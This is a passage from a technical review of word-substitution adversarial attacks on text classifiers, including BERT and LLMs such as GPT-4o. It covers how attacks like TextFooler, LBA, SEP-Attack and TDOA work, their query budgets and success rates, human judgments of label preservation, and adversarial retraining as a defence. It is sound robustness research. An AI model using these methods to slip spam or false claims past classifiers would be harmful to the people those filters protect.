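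Their grammar results may contain an error. They report that readers noticed more grammar mistakes in texts the readers took to be human than in texts they suspected were not. But the question was whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no mistakes. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting a mistake, then readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of the others, as one would expect. This error would also explain why the attack with the most reported mistakes when readers saw only its texts had the fewest new mistakes when they also saw the originals.

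### Where the label changes too

Other studies found that attacks change the correct label much more often. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, had five people rate each of 5,581 texts from twelve attacks, some of which misspell words instead of replacing them. About 81% of the abusive comments kept their label, but only 48% to 52% of the sentiment texts did. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The scoring was strict, because a review that raters placed exactly at the neutral midpoint counted as having lost its label.

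*LBA* (2026), a smaller study, tested five substitution attacks that use only the label the victim classifier outputs. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each attack. They gave the original label 63% to 70% of the time on MR, and 64% to 91% on the longer IMDB reviews. The volunteers' accuracy on unaltered reviews isn't reported, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. Ordinary disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain all the mismatched labels on MR. Long reviews probably keep their label more often because they contain more evidence of the writer's opinion outside the changed words.

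*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports the same weakness in six attack methods. On short Yelp reviews with a clear opinion, the attacks often reversed the sentiment. It therefore evaluates label preservation separately from similarity and fluency. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) likewise asked its 60 volunteers to judge meaning and sentiment in separate tasks.

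The reply is weaker still for tasks in which the label depends on details, as with "kid" and "girl" in the entailment example. In fact-checking, changing one name or number can make a true claim false. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people judged altered fact-checking texts and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. That attack deletes words and takes its replacements from a masked language model, so the figures don't carry over to nearest-neighbour attacks, but they show that an attack can fool a classifier while rarely preserving meaning.

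Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that someone sending spam or false news needs readers to understand the message and believe that a person wrote it. A text that gets the label the attacker wants may therefore still be useless to them. By that standard, an attack whose output readers suspect 60% of the time is a limited threat. But suspicion depends on the setting. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators looked for the altered paragraph in a research article and found synonym substitutions hard to spot, even though they knew the article had been attacked.

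A tester can ask human judges whether each rewrite keeps both its label and its meaning, and remove the failures before calculating the success rate. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) did something similar for a different kind of attack. People and language models rewrote whole statements to fool a classifier, and 349 participants judged whether each rewrite still fitted a summary of the original. The human rewrites fitted less well than the originals, so the researchers excluded the 70 worst. The language models' rewrites did not have this problem, which suggests that rewriting a whole passage may preserve meaning better than replacing its words one at a time.

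### Retraining on the attack's own examples

If an attack finds real weaknesses, training the classifier on its output should help to fix them. The first three attempts gave different answers.

| Experiment | Examples added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack, LSTM, IMDB | 1,000 | No gain in robustness |
| TextFooler, BERT, MR and SNLI | All successes on the training data | Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI |
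| TextFooler and TFAdjusted, BERT, MR | 7,382 and 825 | No significant change over five runs |

In the first experiment, Alzantot and colleagues found that the retrained model labelled nearly all the added examples correctly but did no better against new attacks. It had apparently memorised the examples, which were also few compared with the 25,000 original reviews.

The other two experiments conflict more directly, because both used TextFooler's examples to retrain BERT on MR. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each version of the data, with different random seeds, and found that robustness varied a great deal between seeds and even between stages of training. They suggest that TextFooler's developers may have trained only one model on each version and seen an improvement by chance. If so, their seven-point gain would be weak evidence.

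Retraining on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered ordinary test accuracy, while retraining on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. We would expect this if some of TextFooler's examples had the wrong label, since retraining gives every altered text the label of its original. But there were nine times as many TextFooler examples, so the difference could be due to their number instead.

Hauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more data and again got mixed results. They added 103,026 TextFooler examples to the AG News training set, and the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp they added 179,335 examples, and the success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. They suggest that Yelp reviews are easier to attack, so the examples contain fewer changes and the model learns less from them.

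A method that takes less computation worked better on Yelp. During training, Hauser and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the words in each text, swapping important words for random neighbours with a cosine above 0.5, without running an attack. TextFooler's success rate fell to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Part of the reason may be that TextFooler relies on rare words, which are less likely to fool a model that has seen them more often in training. In the AG News training data, the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times, and their replacements 18 times.

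They also had the classifier make eight randomly altered copies of each text it received and combine its predictions for them. This brought the attack's success rate below 5%. But the attack had searched for weaknesses in the classifier without this step, so an attacker who could query the complete system might succeed more often.

### A2T

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to make retraining practical. Running an attack on a large training set is slow, so A2T ranks all the words in a text at once using the victim model's gradients, which show how sensitive its output is to each word. This requires white-box access, which a developer training the model already has. A2T also replaces USE with a smaller encoder. It took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 288 for TextFooler.

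A2T strictly limits substitutions. It requires a word cosine of at least 0.8 and a sentence cosine of at least 0.9, and it changes at most 10% of the words. Yoo and Qi based the two cosine thresholds on advice from Morris and colleagues. The method creates new examples before each of three passes through the training data, so the examples target the model's current weaknesses and not only those of an earlier version.

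The table gives attack success rates against BERT, averaged over three runs, with ordinary training first and A2T training second.

| Dataset | A2T's own attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
| MR | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% |

The training works well against the attack it used. Against TextFooler, it clearly helps only on IMDB. The changes of one or two points on MR and Yelp could easily be due to chance. Ordinary accuracy rose slightly on three of the four datasets, so the training did little harm.

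The distance limit is one likely reason for the gap. A2T trains the model on replacements with a cosine of at least 0.8, while TextFooler can use words down to 0.5, most of which are absent from the training data. Hauser and colleagues used random replacements down to 0.5, which gave more protection against TextFooler on Yelp. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that a model becomes robust mainly to the range of replacements it has trained on. A developer who wants protection against a looser attack may have to train on looser replacements, even though more of the training examples will then have the wrong label.

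## Comparing attacks under the same constraints

Jin and colleagues' 2019 paper compares TextFooler's 95.8% success rate on SNLI with the genetic attack's 70.0%. The attacks differed in their constraints as well as their search methods, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that TextFooler's search is better. TextFooler had more neighbours to choose from, a looser distance threshold and no cap on changed words, and any wrong label counted as a success.

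Yoo and colleagues criticise the comparison for another mismatch. TextFooler filters texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack uses a language model. They describe a worse case from 2019, in which the developers of a sampling attack claimed that it beat the genetic attack, although they had placed no limit on changes in meaning.

### Exchanging the search methods

Morris and colleagues separated the two factors by running both searches against BERT on 1,000 MR reviews, first under TextFooler's constraints and then under the stricter TFAdjusted constraints.

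| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeds slightly more often under both sets of constraints, contrary to what the 2019 comparison implied. Changing the search changes the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints changes it by more than 80. The experiment used a different dataset from the SNLI comparison, so it can't show how much each cause contributed to the 25.8-point gap there, but it makes a better search an unlikely explanation.

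Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the two searches also produced texts of similar quality. Raters gave the greedy search's texts 4.06 out of 5 for preserving meaning and the genetic search's texts 4.11. (The paper's main results give 4.18 for the greedy search on MR, and 4.06 for IMDB, so one figure may be in the wrong place.)

The genetic search made 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under TextFooler's constraints, and 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's, for its small advantage. Stricter constraints reduced the greedy search's queries because fewer candidates reached the victim model. They increased the genetic search's queries, probably because it failed more often and then ran through all its generations. If the averages cover every attacked text, the genetic search made about 81,000 extra queries for each extra success under TextFooler's constraints.

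Another table in the paper gives TextFooler's success rate on MR as 86.6% instead of 91.1%. The lower figure follows exactly from Jin and colleagues' 2019 accuracies, as do the table's IMDB and Yelp figures. Morris and colleagues may have reused the original results in one table and run the attack again for the other. The gap between the two TextFooler figures is larger than the gap between the two searches, so a fair comparison needs both attacks to run in the same code against the same copy of the victim model.

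### A benchmark of search methods

Yoo and colleagues extended this kind of test to more searches. Besides the genetic algorithm and TextFooler's deletion ranking, they tested the following:

- Full greedy search tries every available replacement at every position, keeps the best resulting text and repeats.
- Beam search does the same but keeps several texts after each round, four or eight in these tests.
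- Particle swarm optimization keeps a population of texts and mixes each one with its own best earlier version and the best text found so far.

They ran every search with three sources of replacements, or "search spaces". The first used counter-fitted neighbours with a minimum word cosine of 0.9 and a minimum BERTScore of 0.9. The second used HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units, with the same BERTScore limit but no limit on word distance. The third used WordNet synonyms with a minimum USE angular similarity of 0.9. All three required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word.

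The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The searches had no query limit.

| Search | Yelp, counter-fitted | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, counter-fitted | MR, HowNet | MR, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 59.4% (69) |
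| Beam, eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

On MR with counter-fitted neighbours, three different searches reached the same 21.8%. This suggests they found nearly all the successes the constraints allowed, so a better search would gain little. With HowNet, the weakest and strongest searches on MR differed by 29 points. The choice of search can therefore matter a great deal when there are many candidates and the attack isn't already succeeding on nearly every text.

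The pattern is the same on SNLI. With counter-fitted neighbours, the five searches in the table had success rates between 18.5% and 20.1%. Full greedy search needed seven queries per success, compared with 22 for deletion ranking. The texts are short and few words have a neighbour above 0.9, so trying every replacement takes fewer queries than deleting every word.

Long texts reverse this advantage, because doubling a text's length means about twice as many queries for deletion ranking but about four times as many for full greedy and beam search. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and deletion ranking for texts longer than a few sentences or when time is short. If only the success rate matters, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimization.

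They don't recommend the genetic algorithm. In 15 tests, nine on BERT and six on an LSTM, it used more queries than the eight-text beam search 11 times and had a higher success rate only once. This is compatible with the result from Morris and colleagues, who found that the genetic algorithm beat deletion ranking, the only method they compared it with. It usually beats deletion ranking in this benchmark too.

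Even under identical constraints, the search method can affect the quality of the altered texts. With counter-fitted neighbours, beam search changed 3.2% of the words and deletion ranking changed 6.9% in the Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, rose by 20% with beam search and 47% with deletion ranking.

### Recent attacks that save queries

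Attacks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to use fewer queries or less information from the victim model. Their reported success rates are high, but only one of the four below was compared with other attacks under clearly equal constraints.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Limits on changes | Example result | Equal constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid selection | WordNet | No distance limit | DistilBERT, IMDB: 98% with 362 queries | Yes |
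| LBA | Synonym sets, source not named | Same part of speech, no distance limit given | BERT, MR: 90.7% with 50 queries | Same starting texts for label-only attacks, but not for TextFooler |
| SEP-Attack | Synonym sets, source not named in the method section | Distance between texts at most 0.15 | BERT, Yelp: 93.0% with 10 queries | Not specified in the experimental settings |
| TDOA | A synonym tool, not named | Stops once text similarity falls to 0.94 | GPT-4.1, SST-5: 50.8% with one query | Not specified |

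*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* replaces TextFooler's word-by-word ranking with hybrid selection, a quicker way to find an influential word. The attack splits the text into parts, deletes each part in turn and keeps the one whose deletion lowers the correct label's score most. It splits that part again in the same way until what remains is no more than 10% of the text, then deletes the remaining words one at a time. If a 200-word review is split into three each time, finding the first word takes about 17 queries instead of 200. Finding the next word takes more queries, so the total saving is smaller.

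Every selection method in the paper used the same replacement step, so the comparison is fair. On IMDB, word-by-word selection succeeded against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 99% of texts with 425 queries. The best hybrid version, which first splits the review into sentences, succeeded on 98% with 362 queries, 15% fewer. An earlier method that repeatedly halves the text needed 484 queries, and the hybrid's reduction relative to that method is close to the paper's headline figure of 25.82%. The hybrid also changed slightly more words, 9% instead of 7%.

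*LBA* describes an attack that uses only the predicted label. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, restores as many original words as it can, and uses its remaining queries to look for a better version. With 50 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of MR reviews, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler, even though TextFooler had access to the confidence scores.

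This doesn't show that labels are more useful than scores, because the attacks also differ in other ways. TextFooler rejects any replacement that fails its similarity check, whereas LBA uses similarity only to choose between texts and can return a successful text however low its similarity is. TextFooler also uses queries to rank words before it replaces any. With 150 queries, its success rate rises to 73.2%, while LBA's rises only to 94.6%.

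The comparison with other label-only attacks is more informative. They all have the same success rate because they start from the same randomly altered texts, so the paper compares the quality of their outputs. On MR with 50 queries, LBA changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the next best attack. Some of its replacements are still poor, such as changing "top notch" to "top buttocks" in a restaurant review, an output the paper uses to illustrate LBA's superior similarity and fluency.

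*SEP-Attack* prepares its texts without querying the victim model. To attack BERT, for example, it searches for texts that fool a weighted combination of four other classifiers, then submits the ten most promising to BERT. This is a transfer attack, which relies on texts that fool one model to fool another as well. Against BERT, it succeeded on 99.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 7.1% for TextFooler with 100 queries.

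TextFooler's low score is very weak evidence about its search or BERT's robustness. Ranking the words of an average IMDB review takes over 200 queries, so TextFooler would typically use up its 100 queries before replacing a word. The query count for the 99.1% result also excludes queries to the four substitute classifiers, which take computing time even if they don't alert the victim's owner. A fairer comparison is with a transfer attack that uses TextFooler against the substitutes to alter texts. With the same number of queries to the victim, ten, it succeeded on 37.4% of the reviews, though it may have had different constraints.

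*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents TDOA, a transfer attack that needs only one substitute model. The attacker submits 50 texts to the victim model, groups the texts and their labels into three clusters, and trains the substitute to predict the cluster. The attack then replaces words to move each text towards the most distant cluster. It submits either its best version or its best five, and the reported count of one or five queries per text excludes the 50 used to train the substitute.

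TDOA stops when a replacement takes the similarity to its limit of 0.94 or below, but it can still submit the text containing that replacement. A constraint in the usual sense would reject the replacement and return to the previous version.

### Large language models as classifiers

A developer can use a large language model as a classifier by giving it a text and a list of possible labels. These tests cover nine combinations of model and attack. SST-5 contains film reviews on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and Emotion contains tweets with six emotion labels.

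| Model | Attack | Queries per text | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LBA | 50 on MR, 200 on Yelp | MR 89.6%, Yelp 63.1% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | LBA | 50 on MR, 200 on Yelp | MR 96.6%, Yelp 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini variant | LBA | 50 on MR, 200 on Yelp | MR 71.7%, Yelp 50.7% |
| Llama 3 | Hybrid selection | 427 on IMDB, 152 on AG News | IMDB 100%, AG News 66% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SEP-Attack | 10 | AG News 38.7%, Yelp 65.0% |
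| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | SEP-Attack | 10 | AG News 41.6%, Yelp 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | SEP-Attack | 10 | AG News 32.3%, Yelp 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | TDOA | 5 | Emotion 63.7%, SST-5 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | TDOA | 5 | Emotion 75.2%, SST-5 80.7% |

(The tables in *LBA* list its third model as GPT-4o, but the description of the experiment names a GPT-4o mini variant. For hybrid selection, the queries are averages over successful attacks.)

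Word substitutions can change these models' answers, but the table doesn't show which models are more robust, because each attack had different constraints, datasets and query budgets. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-3.5 on every dataset shown. This doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is the weaker classifier, because the texts, attacks and definitions of success were different.

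Wang and colleagues count any change from the model's original answer as a successful attack, so on SST-5 a change from "very positive" to "positive" is enough. A language model can also answer with a word outside the list of labels, so a change from "joy" to "happy" would count even though the two mean nearly the same. Asking the model to label each unaltered text twice would show how often its answer changes without an attack.

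The closest test to TextFooler itself is the transfer attack used as a baseline in *SEP-Attack*. Its texts fooled Llama 3 8B on 10.3% of AG News items and 9.1% of Yelp reviews, Mistral 7B on 16.5% and 16.8%, and GPT-3.5 on 12.8% and 16.3%. These rates are far below TextFooler's usual results against BERT, but the attack had only ten queries and couldn't adapt its texts to the victim's answers. When hybrid selection attacked Llama 3 with access to its scores and no distance limit, its success rate on correctly classified IMDB reviews rounded to 100%. The difference between 9% and 100% is due to the attacker's access and constraints at least as much as to any strength of the model.

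Paraphrasing a text before classifying it can remove some of the altered wording. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the attacked texts, TDOA's success rate with one query fell from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o on Emotion, but only from 50.8% to 44.3% against GPT-4.1 on SST-5.

All the models in the table are older than the leading models of late 2026, and several have only about seven or eight billion parameters. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform, especially since no two of the four attacks use exactly the same constraints. A tester should run the same attack with the same settings on the model in use.

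### A reporting table for one test

The following report describes an invented test of a film-review classifier. It contains the details another tester would need to repeat the attack or compare it with a different one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Victim and texts | BERT trained on MR; 1,000 test reviews, 900 labelled correctly |
| Vectors | Counter-fitted Paragram-SL999, scaled to unit length, with the file name |
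| Neighbour count (N) | 50 |
| Distance threshold (δ) | Cosine of at least 0.7 to the original word |
| Sentence threshold (ε) | Cosine of at least 0.90 |
| Encoder and window | USE version 3; full text, with no exemption for short texts |
| Reference text | The original, not the previous version |
| Other constraints | Same part of speech; no stop words; one change per word |
| Cap on changed words | 20% |
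| Search | Greedy, with deletion ranking |
| Queries | At most 500 per text; average of 60 over all 900 attacks |
| Attack success rate | 225 out of 900, or 25% |
| Human validity | 70 out of 100 randomly chosen successes kept their label and meaning, or 70% |
| Valid success rate | 25% × 70% = 17.5% |

The valid success rate is the success rate multiplied by the share of successes that people accept. Here it is about 18%, or 158 of the 900 reviews. People rated only 100 successes, so the true share of valid ones could plausibly be from about 60% to 80%, which would put the valid success rate between 15% and 20%. The report should also include how many people rated each text, what question they answered and how they labelled the unaltered reviews.

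This calculation can distinguish attacks that have the same raw success rate. *LBA* reports that, with 700 queries per text, its attack and an older label-only attack called HLA both succeeded against BERT on 88.8% of IMDB reviews. Volunteers gave the original label 90.6% of the time for LBA's texts and 64.4% for HLA's. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its label agreement gives a rough valid success rate of 80% for LBA and 57% for HLA, where "valid" means only that the label was preserved. The volunteers' figures come from just 50 texts per attack, but the difference is large.

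The same calculation can show when a higher success rate comes from looser constraints. Suppose the tester lowers δ in the invented test from 0.7 to 0.5, and the success rate rises from 25% to 60%. If people accept only 25% of the successes at 0.5, the valid success rate is 15%. The looser attack fools the classifier more than twice as often but produces fewer acceptable examples.
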